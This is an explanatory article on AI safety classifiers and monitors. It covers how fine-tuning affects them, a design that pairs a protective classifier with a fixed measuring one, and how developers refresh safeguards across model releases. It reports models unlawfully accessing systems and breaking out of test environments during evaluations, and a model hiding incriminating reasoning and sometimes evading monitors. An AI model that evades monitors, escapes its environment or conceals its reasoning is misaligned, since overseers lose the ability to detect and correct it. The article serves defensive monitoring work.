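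An updated classifier can also miss attacks it used to catch, as the 2009 release of SpamAssassin did with one group of old spam. But updates don't always have this effect. After Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard, it misclassified 4 to 8 of 1,290 stored exchanges that it had previously classified correctly, and corrected 3 to 8 of its earlier mistakes. A developer can check for losses by testing every update on a stored collection of old attacks.

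### Can fine-tuning ruin a safety classifier?

The most alarming evidence comes from Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They fine-tuned three safety classifiers on 2,000 harmless examples, then gave each one 20 harmful prompts and searched its replies for words that signal a refusal:

| Classifier | Refusals before | Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning | Refusals after protected fine-tuning |
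|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2B) | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 5% | 15% | 25% |

The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a general dataset that teaches a model to follow instructions and has no moderation labels. Training on them taught the classifier a different task, so it isn't surprising that it got worse at moderation. A developer refreshing a classifier would normally train it on newly labelled safe and unsafe exchanges.

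Refusal rate is also a poor measure of these models, because their main job is to label text, not to decline requests. The original Llama Guard refused only one of the 20 prompts, which is weak evidence of how many it would have labelled unsafe. With so few prompts, a change from 5% to 15% is a difference of two prompts.

Granite Guardian's result is too large to dismiss as noise. After fewer than 200 training steps, its activations for harmful and harmless prompts were nearly identical, and none of its replies to the harmful prompts clearly refused or complied. A collapse this complete could mean that its safety training was unusually fragile, as Hossain and colleagues argue, or that the training run went wrong.

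WildGuard also got worse on a broader test of four benchmarks. It gave unsafe replies to 17.1% of harmful prompts, up from 9.2%, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

The protected fine-tuning penalized changes to the classifier's activations on a small set of safety prompts, along the directions that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. This reduced WildGuard's unsafe replies to 3.6%, below the original level. But in the physical harm category, unsafe replies rose from zero to 10%, possibly because the safety prompts covered that category poorly.

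These experiments are a good reason not to fine-tune a classifier on general data to make it more familiar with a subject, but they are weak evidence against retraining it on moderation labels. Sandoval and Topcu's fine-tuning is closer to a real refresh, and the damage it did was an increase in false alarms, which the developer could measure and largely fix.

### One classifier for protection, another for measurement

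A developer can get much of the benefit of both approaches by running two classifiers. One blocks harmful outputs, and the developer refreshes it whenever necessary. The other stays fixed and only records its verdicts. The fixed classifier remains independent only if the developer doesn't use those verdicts in rewards, in training-data filters or to choose between checkpoints.

Suppose that before a training run, the protective classifier flags 200 of 100,000 outputs and the measuring classifier flags 190. After the run, they flag 40 and 170 respectively. If the unwanted behaviour had nearly disappeared, both numbers should have fallen sharply. Reviewers can then label the 130 or more outputs that only the measuring classifier flagged. If most are harmful, the model has probably learned to get past the protective classifier. If most are harmless, a change in the model's style is probably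 causing false alarms in the measuring classifier.

The harmful examples would be useful for refreshing the protective classifier, but training it on all of them would gradually teach it to flag what the measuring classifier flags. If the protective classifier's verdicts then affected the policy model's training, that training would push the policy model to get past both classifiers. Keeping some examples only for testing reduces this risk.

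A fixed measuring classifier can still miss several things:

- It may never have been able to detect harm in a new language or in an agent's actions, so a steady flag rate doesn't mean the amount of harm is steady.
- It may share weaknesses with the protective classifier, as Wong and colleagues' judges did. A different base model, different training examples and different kinds of input make this less likely.
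- Its own recall can fall as the policy model's writing changes. Comparable readings aren't necessarily accurate ones, so the developer still has to measure its recall on labelled outputs from each new model.
- People can bring it into the selection process without meaning to. If a team keeps adjusting the training until the measuring classifier's flags go down, it is selecting for outputs that this classifier passes.

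The classifier used for measurement should usually read text rather than activations, because retraining can change the policy model's activations, and a probe with fixed weights would then no longer measure the same thing. Even a text classifier will eventually need replacing, and running the old and new versions together for one release makes it possible to compare their measurements.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. It then built a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of test environments, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company modified the version for reinforcement learning to avoid rewarding the model for evading the classifier, but doesn't explain how. Keeping a classifier's score out of the reward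 function isn't always enough to avoid rewarding evasion, because ending a task can act as a penalty if the model loses the points it would have earned.

### What developers do at each release

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the biology safeguards from Fable 5 but updated the cybersecurity safeguards to reduce false alarms. The biology safeguards' weights may still have changed, because any probe that reads the policy model's activations would normally have to be refitted for a new model.

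The cybersecurity system for Fable 5.1 follows the design of the January 2026 Constitutional Classifiers, in which a probe passes suspicious exchanges to a language model. To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, added variations that imitate jailbreaks, and repeatedly added attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks.

Anthropic then ran several tests on the updated system. In one, an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the guarded model, see which attempts the classifiers blocked, and return to an earlier point to try again. The company also used outside testers, and found no jailbreak that it rated critical.

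The classifiers reached the maximum score on a test of harmful cybersecurity exchanges, so the result doesn't show whether each has a wide safety margin or barely passes. The comparison also scored each model with its own safeguards, so it doesn't show how Fable 5's classifiers would have performed on Fable 5.1. Anthropic measured false alarms on defensive programming using sessions from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which may not capture false alarms caused by the way Fable 5.1 itself works.

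Classifiers can change between releases too. Anthropic tells users that its cybersecurity classifiers may change in response to feedback and experience. In its safety roadmap, the company promises protections at least as rigorous as today's but allows the tools, including classifiers, to change.

Even with frequent updates, people still need to judge the results. Anthropic says its tools for monitoring reinforcement learning have changed with every model generation since Claude Sonnet 3.7. By spring 2026, the company was still producing training environments faster than it could check them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. If a developer used such dismissals as labels, the next classifier would learn to ignore the same problems.

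Google's published tests of its Gemini probes covered new kinds of input but kept the policy model fixed, so they don't show how Google checks the probes when it releases a new model.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that its existing production safeguards would have prevented an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It strengthened them for Astra anyway, adding misuse protections and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. OpenAI also monitors Astra's agent tasks during training and evaluation, using systems that read the model's reasoning and can request a security review.

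OpenAI had reason to add monitoring for its new model, Astra, even if the old monitors worked as well as before on old outputs. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers asked Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded.
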